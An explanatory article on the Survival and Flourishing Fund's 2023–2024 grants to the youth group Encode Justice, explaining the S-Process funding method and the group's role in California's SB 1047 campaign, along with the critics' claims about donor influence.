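# The Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants to Encode Justice

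## The fund and the youth group up to the end of 2023

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), an American body that advises wealthy donors on where to give, lists no grant to the youth campaign group Encode Justice in 2023 and one grant of $50,000 in 2024. Its 2025 round included $516,000 for the same group, under the name Encode AI Corporation.

Encode Justice campaigns for laws on artificial intelligence. It backed SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on safety duties for developers of the largest AI models, and the bill's opponents took an interest in who funded its supporters. The meaning of an entry in SFF's list of grants depends on who the donor is and on the unusual method used to set the amounts.

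### Jaan Tallinn and his fund

Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who made his fortune as a co-founder of Skype, funded both grants. He has argued for well over a decade that AI more capable than people could escape human control and end human civilisation. He helped to found the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge and the Future of Life Institute in the United States, which are both concerned with such dangers. He has also invested in companies that build AI. In 2021 he led a $124 million funding round for Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, which gives him a financial interest in a company that would have to follow the laws Encode campaigns for.

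SFF began in 2019 with about $2 million from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that had received the money from Tallinn. Andrew Critch, a mathematician and AI researcher, set up the fund with Tallinn's support and helped design its method. SFF calls itself a "virtual fund". It collects applications, organises people to evaluate them and passes recommendations to donors, whom it calls Funders, who then decide which grants to make and pay for them. SFF also has its own charitable account, which paid for many of its earliest grants, but its list gives Tallinn as a source of the money for every 2023 grant, in a few cases together with the Future of Life Institute. For most purposes, a grant "from SFF" in these years is a grant from Tallinn on SFF's advice.

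### The S-Process

SFF calls its method the S-Process, short for "Simulation Process". The evaluators, called Recommenders, change from round to round. Six took part in each of the two 2023 rounds, but only three of those in the first round agreed to let SFF publish their names.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2023-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2023) sets out the steps. Each Recommender states what a further dollar would be worth to each applicant, given what the applicant would already have. These values form a curve, called a "marginal value function", which normally slopes down because a group's first $50,000 tends to do more good than its tenth $50,000. (In a 2021 round the Recommenders drew each curve by setting the value of the first dollar, the point at which more money would be useless, and the bend of the line between the two.) An algorithm then takes the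 Recommenders in turn, each time giving a small amount of money to the applicant for which that Recommender's curves show the highest value for the next dollar.

The Recommenders see the resulting table of grants, vote on which topics most need discussion, discuss them, and change their curves. The algorithm then runs again. The Recommenders' inputs become final at the end of the last meeting. The Funders draw their own curves, over Recommenders instead of applicants, to set how much they will defer to each one. In 2023, the Funders could also adjust the amounts the algorithm produced.

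An invented example makes the turn-taking easier to follow. A donor has $60,000 and trusts two Recommenders, Ana and Ben, equally, so each directs $30,000 in slices of $10,000. The applicants are a laboratory, a campaign group and a journal. Ana is keen on the laboratory and thinks money for the campaign group would be wasted. Ben is keen on the campaign group and thinks the same of the laboratory. Both find the journal fairly good. They score each successive slice like this:

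| Slice of $10,000 | Laboratory (Ana's score; Ben gives 0) | Campaign group (Ben's score; Ana gives 0) | Journal (both give this score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 10 | 6 |
| Second | 9 | 9 | 5 |
| Third | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Fourth | 4 | 4 | 1 |

Ana gives her first slice to the laboratory, because 10 is higher than 6, and Ben gives his to the campaign group. They make the same choices on their second and third turns, because 9 and 7 are also higher than 6. That uses up the budget, so the laboratory and the campaign group get $30,000 each and the journal gets nothing.

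If the donor had instead averaged the two sets of scores and funded the slices with the highest averages, the journal would have come first, with 6 against 5 for each rival, and all three applicants would have received $20,000. Turn-taking leaves out the journal even though it has the highest average score.

The gap closes as the budget grows. With $80,000 to give, Ana's fourth slice goes to the journal, which she rates at 6, compared with 4 for more money to the laboratory. Ben's fourth slice goes there too, at a rating of 5, because the journal already has Ana's slice. Averaging would give the same totals. The split also depends on how much the donor trusts each of them. If Ana directs $40,000 of the original $60,000 and Ben only $20,000, the laboratory gets $30,000, the campaign group $20,000 and the journal $10,000.

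The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) intends its system to work this way. It wrote that the system generally favours things "at least one Recommender is excited to fund", and that the sums do not represent the group's average opinion. The advantage for a donor is that an odd or new project can be funded if one Recommender is convinced, even if the other five are indifferent. The drawback is that one Recommender's mistake can become a grant unless the others talk that person out of it. A Recommender who strongly objects to a grant can publicly disown it by having it marked with an asterisk, though neither 2023 round has any asterisks. A listed grant is therefore good evidence that somebody on the panel thought the money well spent and that the donor accepted the recommendation, but poor evidence of what the panel as a whole thought.

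The process also doesn't bind the donor, who may give to groups that were not recommended or give more than the recommended amount. In the second round of 2023, the S-Process recommended $223,000 for the physicist Max Tegmark's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Tallinn independently decided to give the group $1 million before the round ended, according to the fund's announcement (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023).

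### Speculation Grants

SFF offers Speculation Grants to applicants who cannot wait the months that a full round takes. In 2022 it gave about 20 volunteers a combined budget of about $4 million, according to its *Ongoing Speculation Grant Announcement*. Each volunteer could approve early grants alone. The applicant still has to file a full application, and the grant is evaluated in the next round. Volunteers whose choices are rated highly in that round get a bigger budget next time.

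The Survival and Flourishing Fund deducts any early money from the total later recommended for an applicant. According to *SFF’s Speculation Grants Program*, which describes the scheme as of February 2025, an applicant that has already received $Y and is recommended a total of $Z gets a further max(0, Z − Y). The 2023 rounds worked the same way. In the first, the AI Objectives Institute had received $140,000 early and was recommended a total of $492,000, so it was due another $352,000. The Centre for the Governance of AI had received $315,000 early but was recommended only $116,000, so it kept the $315,000 and got nothing more.

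SFF's list of all its grants nevertheless shows $116,000 for the Centre in that round, $199,000 less than it would have received under the rule. The list mostly gives recommended amounts, which can differ from what a group was paid.

### Encode Justice

Sneha Revanur was a 15-year-old high school student in San Jose, California, when she started the group to campaign on Proposition 25. In this November 2020 ballot measure, the state's voters decided whether to keep a 2018 law that would have replaced cash bail with risk scores. Under cash bail, defendants can pay to go home before trial, and those who can't afford it may stay in jail. Risk scores are meant to predict whether a person will miss a court date or be arrested again. Local News Matters' *Replacing cash bail* (2020) described a scheme with three tiers of risk, which supporters presented as the end of a system that treated rich and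 poor defendants differently.

Human Rights Watch and bail-bond businesses, whose trade the law would have ended, both opposed Proposition 25. Human Rights Watch's *Californians Should Reject Proposition 25* (2020) argued that the tools were racially biased, that judges would have almost unlimited discretion to lock people up, and that the police and other agencies would gain money and power. According to EPIC's notice *California Voters Reject Proposition to Mandate Pretrial Risk Assessment Use* (2020), 56% of voters rejected the measure. EPIC, a Washington privacy group, was itself critical of such tools.

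Revanur had noticed that few young people were involved in the campaign and recruited her friends to it, working with the American Civil Liberties Union of Southern California. The Williams Record's *Sneha Revanur ’26, founder of Encode Justice, advocates for youth voice* credits them and their partners with stopping the measure. The Record is the student newspaper of the college Revanur later attended. It is not known how many votes the teenagers changed in the statewide contest.

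Accounts of the founding date also differ. According to The Williams Record, the victory inspired Revanur and her friends to found the group. The Christian Science Monitor's June 2021 report, *'An uprising'*, also places the campaign before the founding. Encode Justice's own profile of its founder, *Sneha Revanur*, dates the launch to July 2020, about four months before the vote. Most likely, something informal began during the campaign and became a lasting organisation after it.

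For its first few years the group worked mainly on bias and surveillance. InfluenceWatch's *Encode Justice*, a hostile profile from a conservative research group's website, records that the youth group supported a national ban on facial recognition in 2021 and campaigned that year against the technology in schools. It also records that the youth group lobbied for an "AI Bill of Rights" with audits and limits on surveillance. InfluenceWatch put the membership at more than 600 school and college students in October 2023.

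Revanur's view of the danger changed in the meantime. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation that grew out of effective altruism (a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good), she said she had first worried about people handing decisions to systems that were not good enough. Friends had little success persuading her that much more capable AI was the greater threat, but she changed her mind after using ChatGPT, which came out in her first year at college. She now fears that society is underestimating what AI will be able to do.

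Her change of mind would then have begun in the winter of 2022–23, before any SFF grant. This is her own account, given years later, and the lobbying that InfluenceWatch described in October 2023 was still largely about discrimination and surveillance. But her account is evidence against the simplest version of the idea that money from AI-safety donors turned a civil-rights group towards the donors' concerns.

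Encode Justice's early funding came from other sources. On an undated page, the group thanks individual donors, the Omidyar Network (eBay founder Pierre Omidyar's philanthropic organisation), the Heising-Simons Foundation, America's Promise Alliance, the Responsible Technology Youth Power Fund, the Princeton Prize in Race Relations and the We Are Family Foundation. Tallinn and SFF are not on the list. InfluenceWatch, citing a Politico article of May 2023, calls Omidyar the group's first and main funder.

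Omidyar's money may also have reached the group through the Youth Power Fund, which opened for applications in February 2023 with $1.5 million from eleven backers. Omidyar Network's *First of Its Kind Fund to Power Youth Leadership in Responsible Technology* (2023) names Omidyar as one of them. *Young Leaders in Technology Granted $2 Million*, an announcement by Susan Crown Exchange, another backer, reports that Encode Justice was then one of 26 groups to share $2 million. An even split would have given each about $77,000.

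In 2023 the group also had a fiscal sponsor, a registered charity that receives and handles money on a project's behalf. InfluenceWatch describes Encode Justice as a project of Future Incubator, a programme run jointly by the advocacy group March On and its youth arm. Anyone searching a grant list for Encode Justice therefore has to look for March On too.

### The record for 2023

SFF ran two rounds that year. Its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* puts the first at $21 million, about twice the estimate, and the second at $21.29 million. The second figure includes $9.62 million from Lightspeed Grants, a separate programme with its own evaluators. Tallinn was its largest funder, and SFF published the Lightspeed awards alongside its own at his request. Neither round's announcement has a row for Encode Justice or names March On as a receiving charity, and none of the Lightspeed rows mentions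 Encode or Revanur.

This is enough to reject any claim that SFF publicly recommended a grant to Encode Justice in 2023. SFF warned at the time that it might add grants to the announcements later, but its combined list, which runs to 2026, still shows no 2023 grant to the group, so a late addition is now unlikely.

Other possibilities are harder to rule out. The lists leave out unsuccessful applicants, so Encode Justice may have applied in 2023 and failed, or never applied. More than sixty of the Lightspeed rows give only a short nickname for the project, with the receiving charity still to be announced. The combined list also omits a $460,000 recommendation to PIBBSS, a research programme, that appears in the announcement of the first round, perhaps because the grant fell through or took another form. SFF's separate list of Speculation Grants has no Encode row either, but this is weak evidence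 that Encode received none, because the list also lacks early grants that appear in the 2023 announcements, such as $490,000 to Apollo Research.

Tallinn could also have given privately. Some of his money went to organizations that make their own grants, such as the Long-Term Future Fund, and SFF's lists do not include those grants. There is no sign that any of his money reached Encode Justice in 2023, though SFF's lists alone cannot rule it out.

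## 2024: the campaign for SB 1047 and the $50,000 grant

In February 2024, Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 with Encode Justice as one of three co-sponsors. In California, a co-sponsor is an outside organisation that formally backs a bill and helps the legislator draft and promote it. The other two co-sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the political arm of a research charity, and Economic Security California Action, a progressive group that wants more people to share in the benefits of AI. *Things I learned making the SB 1047 documentary* traces the bill to September 2023, when Wiener published a placeholder version to attract co-sponsors.

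### What the bill required

The bill changed a good deal in the legislature. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 2 April, describes an early version that covered any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetical operations, and any model likely to perform as well as one. The senator's office said in *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence* that it expected such models to cost over $100 million to train and to be substantially more powerful than any that existed then.

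Before training a model, a developer had to decide whether it could rule out a "hazardous capability". A model had such a capability if it could make certain disasters much easier to cause, such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The developer had to certify its answer under penalty of perjury. If it could not rule out the danger, it needed strong cybersecurity, a written safety plan and a way to shut the model down completely. A new state office would review the certificates.

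*All Eyes on Sacramento* (Kohler, 2024) describes the milder bill that the legislature passed, which no longer included the perjury clause or the new office. It applied only to models that met a computing threshold and cost more than $100 million to train, and to versions of them that cost more than $10 million to adapt. Developers had to take "reasonable care" to avoid causing or enabling a catastrophe. They also had to publish a redacted safety plan, keep the ability to shut down the copies they controlled, and hire an outside auditor every year.

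Under the bill, the state's attorney general could sue for damages or a court order and, in limited circumstances such as actual harm, for a fine. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger on AI who also evaluated applications for SFF that year, gives the amounts in his *Guide to SB 1047*. For a first violation that led to harm, the fine was 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and for later ones it was 30%. For a model that cost $200 million in computing to train, the fines would be $20 million and $60 million. The bill also required developers to report a safety incident within 72 hours.

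Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill and predicted it would hamper innovation. Anthropic, which would also have had to follow it, suggested amendments and gave measured support after legislators adopted some of them. Others thought the amendments had weakened the bill too much. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection told members that the requirements were "not onerous", partly because so few models would cost enough to fall under them.

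The Assembly passed the bill 49 to 15 and the Senate 29 to 9, according to *SB 1047 our side of the story*, a post by the blogger Scott Alexander that draws on anonymous supporters of the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He argued that a law aimed only at the most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He then convened a group of experts to develop a different framework, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

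### Encode Justice's part in the campaign

Encode Justice's contribution to the bill's contents is hard to establish. Revanur said at the launch that it was "incredible to see youth input embedded in this landmark bill". Alexander wrote that the bill owed much of its detail and support to the three co-sponsors. He attributed the plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster, to the Economic Security group, and guessed that the Center for AI Safety had supplied the technical expertise. He warmly praised Encode as a youth movement but did not credit it with any particular clause.

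The group's public campaigning is easier to trace. On 15 May Revanur answered common criticisms of the bill in a podcast episode, *#9 Sneha Revanur on founding Encode Justice, California's SB-1047, and youth advocacy* (2024). In *California shouldn’t buy Big Tech talking point that AI regulation will hurt* (2024), Sunny Gandhi, Encode's vice president of political affairs, urged readers of the news site CalMatters to reject the claim that regulation would damage innovation. Articles collected on Encode's *In the news* page also quote him on the bill.

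Encode also looked for allies in Hollywood. According to Dean Ball, a policy writer whom Alexander quotes, it recruited more than a hundred members of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. Ball thought the actors knew little about catastrophic risk and supported the bill because they disliked AI in general. Alexander had a similar impression of the union's own letter to Newsom, but he found more specific concern about existential risk in a later open letter. Even on Ball's account, Encode had brought in well-known people whom AI safety researchers had not usually reached.

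Gandhi's longest defence of the bill, *Setting the Record Straight*, was a reply to eight House Democrats from California. They had written to Newsom on 15 August recommending a veto, and Gandhi answered about a week later. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, issued a statement similar to their letter, and eight business and policy groups cited the letter in their own appeal to the governor, *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047*. The campaign had already posted a reply on its website to one of the eight Democrats, Zoe Lofgren, dated 11 August (*Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024)).

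The members of Congress had argued that the science of testing AI models was too young to support legal duties. Gandhi replied that society should not wait for perfect information, and that leading companies had already promised the White House they would do much of this testing. Those promises are good evidence that the tests were possible, but weaker evidence that a court could judge whether a company had done them well enough, because a voluntary promise never requires a court to do so.

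Gandhi also denied that developers would have to follow testing guidance that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, had not yet written. That objection applied to the bill's early version, which required developers to implement all such guidance. The final version only required them to consider it. Gandhi pointed out that anyone who spent more than $10 million adapting a freely released model would take over responsibility for its safety, and that the original developer did not have to be able to shut down copies outside its control.

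His claim about public opinion needs more caution. He cited a poll in which 77% of likely California voters supported the bill. According to Alexander, people on both sides later agreed on the wording of another poll, which found lower but still strong support, with 62% in favour and 25% against.

Gandhi agreed with the House Democrats that SB 1047 did nothing about deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or recordings of real people. He said Encode was working separately on pornographic deepfakes, civil liberties and military AI. The deepfake bills that Encode promoted by name, the TAKE IT DOWN Act and the DEFIANCE Act, were federal. SB 1047 is the only state bill of 2024 on which Encode's role is well documented.

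### How the round arrived at $50,000

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* (2024) added two specialised tracks to the usual one, which SFF renamed the Main Track. The Freedom Track was for work on free speech, privacy and other liberties, and on the right of territories to govern themselves. The Fairness Track was for work on discrimination, monopoly and wider participation in decisions about AI. SFF thought that panels seeking agreement across political lines might neglect freedom and fairness, because one side or the other tends to claim each value.

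Applicants could flag their application for one of the new tracks, but Recommenders in all three could fund any eligible applicant. SFF also introduced a fourth source of recommendations, the Synthetic Mean Recommender. This simulated evaluator uses the average of all twelve Recommenders' estimates, with equal weight for each person. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) gives these results:

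| Source of the recommendation | Recommenders | Total for all applicants | Encode Justice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main Track | 6 | $11.78 million | $0 |
| Freedom Track | 3 | $3.29 million | $21,000 |
| Fairness Track | 3 | $2.26 million | $0 |
| Synthetic Mean Recommender | Simulated | $1.69 million | $29,000 |
| Whole round | 12 | $19.01 million | $50,000 |

The money was for general support, with the March On Foundation as the receiving charity.

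The Fairness Track's zero is surprising, given that Encode began as a campaign against biased algorithms. SFF did not publish reasons, and a zero does not mean the Recommenders thought the group worthless. According to *Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund 2024 Round* by Mowshowitz, who sat on the Freedom Track, Recommenders still took turns, in steps of $1,000. An applicant just below the cut on every Recommender's list therefore gets nothing. SFF also only required Recommenders to skim each eligible application, so some may not have looked closely at Encode's.

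The Synthetic Mean Recommender can help an applicant in that position. Suppose the donor in the earlier example still lets Ana and Ben direct $30,000 each, but also lets a simulated evaluator direct another $10,000 using the average of their scores. Ana and Ben still give the journal nothing. The simulated evaluator gives it all $10,000, because the journal's first slice has an average score of 6 and neither rival's first slice averages more than 5.

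In the real round, this feature provided 58% of Encode's money but only about 9% of the total. Three other applicants (History Lab, Pour Demain and The Future Society) got nothing from any track, so their whole recommendation came from the average. Encode's result may mean that many Recommenders mildly liked it, but a few very high scores could also have lifted the average, and SFF published totals for each track, not individual scores. At least one Freedom Track Recommender liked Encode enough to give it money directly.

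Scott Alexander, who praised Encode after the veto, was one of the six Main Track Recommenders. His scores counted towards the average, but Encode received no money from that track.

The "($10,000)" beside Encode's total in SFF's table was an advance on that total, not an extra payment. Seven applicants in the table have a bracketed figure larger than their recommendation, and the differences add up to about $847,000. This matches the $0.85 million that SFF reports as early money in excess of its recommendations, so the bracketed figures must be full Speculation Grants. Encode was therefore due another $40,000, for a total of $50,000.

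The $10,000 Speculation Grant is weak evidence of enthusiasm. For the first time, applicants needed a Speculation Grant to guarantee evaluation in the main round. Encode's was the smallest in the table, and twenty other applicants had the same amount.

### The size of the grant

Encode's $50,000 was about 0.26% of the money recommended in the round. Only 12 of the 80 applicants on the list had smaller recommendations, and the median recommendation was about $143,500. Mowshowitz wrote in *The Big Nonprofits Post* that the round had more than twice as many applications as the one he had worked on in 2021, and that their quality was consistently higher.

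The recommendation for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a fellow co-sponsor of the bill, was $1,621,000, about 32 times Encode's $50,000. The Action Fund received $1,120,000 of that early, as Speculation Grants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund also lists $1,000,000 for the Action Fund in 2024 from its Initiative Committee, which chooses grants without applications. That brings the year's total to $2,621,000, about 52 times Encode's amount. The third co-sponsor, Economic Security California Action, is not listed in the round.

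These were also general grants, so it would be wrong to count the whole $2.6 million as spending on SB 1047. But if Tallinn's money affected the campaign, it much more likely did so through the Action Fund than through Encode.

In *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2024 S-Process Round* (2024), SFF estimated what the same Recommenders would have given with larger budgets. The Action Fund would have received another $140,000 if the budget had been $5 million larger, and another $290,000 if it had been $10 million larger. The March On Foundation has no row in the results, but SFF left out any increase that was both under $100,000 and under 10% of the applicant's request. Encode might therefore have received a small increase, though a large one is unlikely.

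### Could the grant have paid for the campaign?

Encode co-sponsored SB 1047 from February, nearly five months before SFF's application deadline of 1 July. The date of its Speculation Grant is not public, but the prospect of this money probably did not draw the group into the campaign.

Encode could have received $10,000 of the money in time for the last stages of the campaign, while Gandhi was answering the House Democrats or while supporters were pressing Newsom to sign. SFF set 17 July as the final day for Speculation Grants that would count in the round, so one of its volunteers very probably approved the $10,000 by then. SFF usually pays such grants between three weeks and three months after approval. If the volunteer approved the grant on 17 July, that would have meant payment between 7 August and 17 October, and earlier approval would have brought the money sooner.

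The remaining $40,000 probably came too late to help the campaign. SFF expected to announce its recommendations in September or October and to pay three weeks to three months later. If it announced them on 1 September, the earliest payment date would have been 22 September, a week before the veto. The announcement may have come later, as SFF lists only the year, 2024.

Payment dates do not completely settle whether the grant helped fund the campaign. General support is not tied to a project, and if Encode learned of the recommendation before the public did, it could have spent its savings in August, expecting the grant money in the autumn. Even so, $50,000 would have paid for only a small part of a campaign that lasted most of the year and involved two other co-sponsors.

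It is also not certain that Encode received the full amount. SFF publishes its grant recommendations rather than records of payment, and it warned in 2024 that some grants might not happen if Tallinn found them too difficult or slow to complete. Encode's undated list of funders does not mention Tallinn or SFF. The grant is still on SFF's combined list two years later, so it was most likely paid, but neither SFF nor Encode has published proof of payment.

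Encode had another AI safety donor that year, the Future of Life Institute. The institute's *2024 Grants* lists general support for Encode, described as young people "mobilizing policymakers and the public" for human-centred AI. Tallinn helped to found the institute, but this grant was separate from SFF's round. The institute's summary gives no amount or payment date, so it is unclear which grant was larger or whether the institute's money arrived before the veto.

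## 2024: how opponents used the sponsors' funding, and the replies

Opponents of SB 1047 often wrote about the money behind it. They focused mostly on the Center for AI Safety, whose political arm co-sponsored the bill, or on effective altruism (EA) as a whole, and gave little attention to Encode Justice.

### What the critics wrote

In July 2024 Garry Tan, the chief executive of the startup incubator Y Combinator, replied "EA just doing EA things" to a social media list of EA-linked organisations that supported the bill, some of which Tallinn had funded. Goldman (2024) reported the remark in Fortune on 15 July, in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*, without naming the groups on the list. If Encode was on it, SFF's 2024 round is unlikely to be the reason, because Encode could have received no more than its $10,000 Speculation Grant from that round by then.

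In August, Pirate Wires, a technology news and opinion site, published a longer attack by Dean Ball, *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047*. Lawfare introduced Ball on its podcast as a research fellow at the Mercatus Center at George Mason University. In the article, Ball wrote that the Center for AI Safety had received nearly $10 million from Open Philanthropy, a large funder of EA projects, and had drafted the bill "in all but name".

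Ball traced Wiener's sympathy for EA to housing. Open Philanthropy had given about $5 million to groups that wanted more homebuilding, including $500,000 to one that sponsored a Wiener housing bill. This is weak evidence that donors shaped his views on AI, because they may simply have agreed with him about housing. Ball had better evidence about the Center for AI Safety, quoting its senior policy counsel, Nathan Calvin, who said it had set up its Action Fund after policymakers, including Wiener, asked about having "a vehicle that could do more direct policy work".

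Ball also pointed to a possible conflict of interest. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, had co-founded a startup that might have sold compliance services under the bill. After Pirate Wires covered it, he announced he would divest. In his account of the campaign, Scott Alexander defended Hendrycks, writing that he had given away about $20 million in AI company shares. Alexander later corrected this. The startup stake was worth far less, and the $20 million was a stake in Elon Musk's xAI that Hendrycks says he turned down.

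Brian Chau, who ran the advocacy group Alliance for the Future, wrote more bluntly about the donors. In *The Endgame of California's Anti-AI Bill*, an August post in his newsletter, he claimed that billionaires who believed in "human extinction" were paying the Center's salaries, and that the bill served only them. He did not name the billionaires in that post, but in *California Lawmakers Face Backlash Over Doomsday-Driven AI Bill* he named three backers of the AI safety movement: Tallinn; the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, who finances Open Philanthropy; and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

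The broadest criticism came from Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes the AI Panic newsletter. In *Effective Altruism's Bait-and-Switch* (April 2024), she argued that EA had attracted recruits with charity for the world's poor while its leaders cared more about AI. In a review of the year on 30 December, she called the AI safety movement "top-down" and named the same three donors as Chau. She put the movement's funding at $1.6 billion. About two-fifths of that was a cryptocurrency gift to the Future of Life Institute, so the total is a poor guide to what Tallinn gave.

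| Critic | Date in 2024 | Main target | Tallinn named? | Encode named? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tan | July | EA-linked supporters of the bill | In the list he answered | Not known |
| Ball | August | Center for AI Safety, Open Philanthropy and EA | No | No |
| Chau's newsletter | August | Center for AI Safety and its donors | No | No |
| Weiss-Blatt | December | The AI safety movement | Yes | No |

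None of these critics cited SFF's $50,000 grant to Encode. SFF had not yet announced the grant in July and August, so they could not have cited it then. Ball criticised Encode by name after the veto, but over the actors it had recruited rather than its donors.

Wiener and Encode mostly defended what was in the bill. Wiener told Goldman it was a "light touch, basic safety bill". He had already published a letter accusing Y Combinator and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz of "inaccurate, inflammatory statements". Sunny Gandhi of Encode said he had not expected such a large counter-offensive, because Encode tried to focus on "super-reasonable issues". In Goldman's article, neither man addressed the donors.

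### Was Encode a front?

None of the critics in the table called Encode a front for wealthy donors, but Weiss-Blatt's description of a top-down movement could lead readers to suspect that it was one. The charge would be true only if someone behind the group had set it up or could tell it what to do.

Encode's history makes that unlikely. It grew out of a teenagers' campaign about bail, and its first main funder was reportedly Pierre Omidyar, who is also a billionaire but was not one of the donors these critics had in mind. A donor would also struggle to control an organisation with $10,000, which is probably the most that Encode had received from SFF for nearly all of the 2024 campaign.

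If the Future of Life Institute's undisclosed grant was large, though, Encode depended on AI safety money more than SFF's figures suggest.

Alexander, who had a connection to the funding himself, wrote his account after the veto. He also presents Encode as the teenagers' own creation, describing young people who decided that their generation should be heard on AI and built a movement of about a thousand members.

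Alexander had been a Recommender on SFF's Main Track that year. According to SFF, the track recommended nothing for Encode, but it recommended $1,508,000 for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and $1,050,000 for the Center itself. Together, these two amounts made up more than a fifth of the track's total. Alexander's post openly takes the supporters' side but does not mention his work for SFF.

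Weiss-Blatt gives another reason not to rely on Alexander's word alone. She quotes a 2015 comment in which he discussed AI risk as a cause for EA and wrote that "we should be kind of quiet about it in public-facing spaces". He was giving advice about EA's recruitment long before Encode existed, so the comment is not evidence that Encode hid anything.

### Did the donors set its agenda?

Donors can also change a group they did not create, and Encode's priorities moved from biased algorithms towards catastrophes. Wiener told Goldman that other California bills dealt with algorithmic discrimination and deepfakes, and that "you can't do everything in one bill".

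Revanur says she changed her mind well before SFF's grant. AI safety donors more likely found a group that had already moved towards their view. The hope of future grants could have encouraged the move, but there is no direct evidence that it did.

Encode also continued to work on issues that had little to do with extinction. In *School District Brief*, an undated guide to protecting pupils from sexual deepfakes, Revanur warned that boys as young as 13 were using deepfake tools. An organisation that took its whole agenda from donors worried about extinction would have had little reason to write the guide.

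The AI safety community's influence on the bill itself is easier to show. Alexander recalls that somebody asked his former girlfriend to explain AI risk to a state senator, and months later she heard that the senator had been thinking hard about how to help. Alexander also cites a New York Times report that Wiener got the idea at "A.I. salons" in San Francisco. Both stories fit Ball's claim that the bill grew out of that community, but Encode appears in neither. Wiener had published a placeholder bill to attract co-sponsors before Encode's role became public, so the group may have taken on much of the bill's agenda by joining a project others had begun.

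Ball exaggerated when he wrote that almost everyone relevant outside EA had opposed the bill for months. In the spring, the California Senate Judiciary Committee recorded support from "a host of tech companies and labor organizations". Alexander joked that the third co-sponsor, Economic Security California Action, was not "part of our conspiracy".

### Tallinn's stake in Anthropic

As an investor in Anthropic, Tallinn could profit from a law that helped the company against its competitors. In 2024 opponents usually made a more general argument about "regulatory capture", in which rules end up serving the companies they are supposed to restrain. For example, the industry group Chamber of Progress claimed in *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* that the bill discriminated against startups. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported the more specific charge that AI safety advocates were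 promoting regulation that would favour Anthropic. Tallinn did not respond to the newspaper's request for comment.

SB 1047 could plausibly have helped Anthropic, because the company already had a written plan for managing catastrophic risks and the bill would have put the same burden on competitors without one. But Google and OpenAI had similar plans and still opposed the bill, and Anthropic's position was mixed.

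According to Goldman, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on a podcast in June 2024 that this kind of regulation was premature. On 23 July, Anthropic (2024) told the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee that it did not support the bill "in its current form". It promised support only if legislators made all its proposed changes.

Anthropic wanted developers to publish safety plans but decide what went into them. Under its proposal, the state could act before harm occurred only in a few cases, such as when a company lied about its plan or a catastrophe was imminent. If a catastrophe happened, the quality of the plan would help determine whether the developer had taken reasonable care. Anthropic also asked legislators to drop the proposed state office and extend the deadline for reporting a safety incident from 72 hours to 15 days.

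Legislators removed the office but kept the 72-hour deadline. In a letter to Newsom on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) described the result as "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill". Amodei, who signed the letter, wrote that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", but that the company was not certain. He still worried that the attorney general could seek court orders before any harm had occurred. Alexander wrote that Anthropic "ultimately came out in support", which is a little too strong, because Amodei did not ask Newsom to sign the bill.

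Anthropic therefore influenced the final text, and people worried about Tallinn's investment can fairly point to that. But it mostly asked for lighter duties, and the changes applied to its competitors too. It also wrote that the bill would largely exempt smaller developers. Anthropic had an interest in the bill, but the $100 million threshold supports this claim. There is no evidence that Tallinn was involved in the letters, and he was warning about AI before the company was founded.

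Alexander thought the opposition of OpenAI, Google and Meta disproved the claim of regulatory capture. Their opposition is strong evidence that the big developers as a group did not want the bill. It is weaker evidence against the charge about Tallinn, because a law that hurt those three could still have helped Anthropic.

He also found that shares in Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet and Microsoft rose by about 0.5% on average after the veto, the same as the Nasdaq index. Prediction markets had given the bill a 33% chance of becoming law the day before, so the veto should have moved prices if investors expected the law to do these companies much harm or good. One day's prices could easily hide a small effect, and Anthropic was not publicly traded.

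### The opponents' own interests

Many of the bill's opponents also had money at stake. Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz, which both campaigned against the bill, invest in technology startups. The Senate committee listed the Chamber of Progress and "a coalition of industry associations" as opponents.

Alexander pointed to Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor whose article against the bill influenced the House Democrats' letter and Nancy Pelosi's statement. Li had founded a billion-dollar AI company backed by Andreessen Horowitz, but the article, the letter and the statement didn't mention the company. Alexander also wrote that Ron Conway, an investor who had given $200,000 to help Newsom survive a 2021 recall vote, had apparently lobbied against SB 1047.

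These interests do not cancel out Tallinn's, but a reader who discounts Encode's case because of a $50,000 grant has at least as much reason to be wary of investors with much more at stake. Ball's later comments also show why the bill's merits should be judged separately from its supporters' funding. On the Lawfare podcast, he called transparency about safety plans, one of the bill's central ideas, "just a good idea in general for the industry".

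### One donor and two co-sponsors

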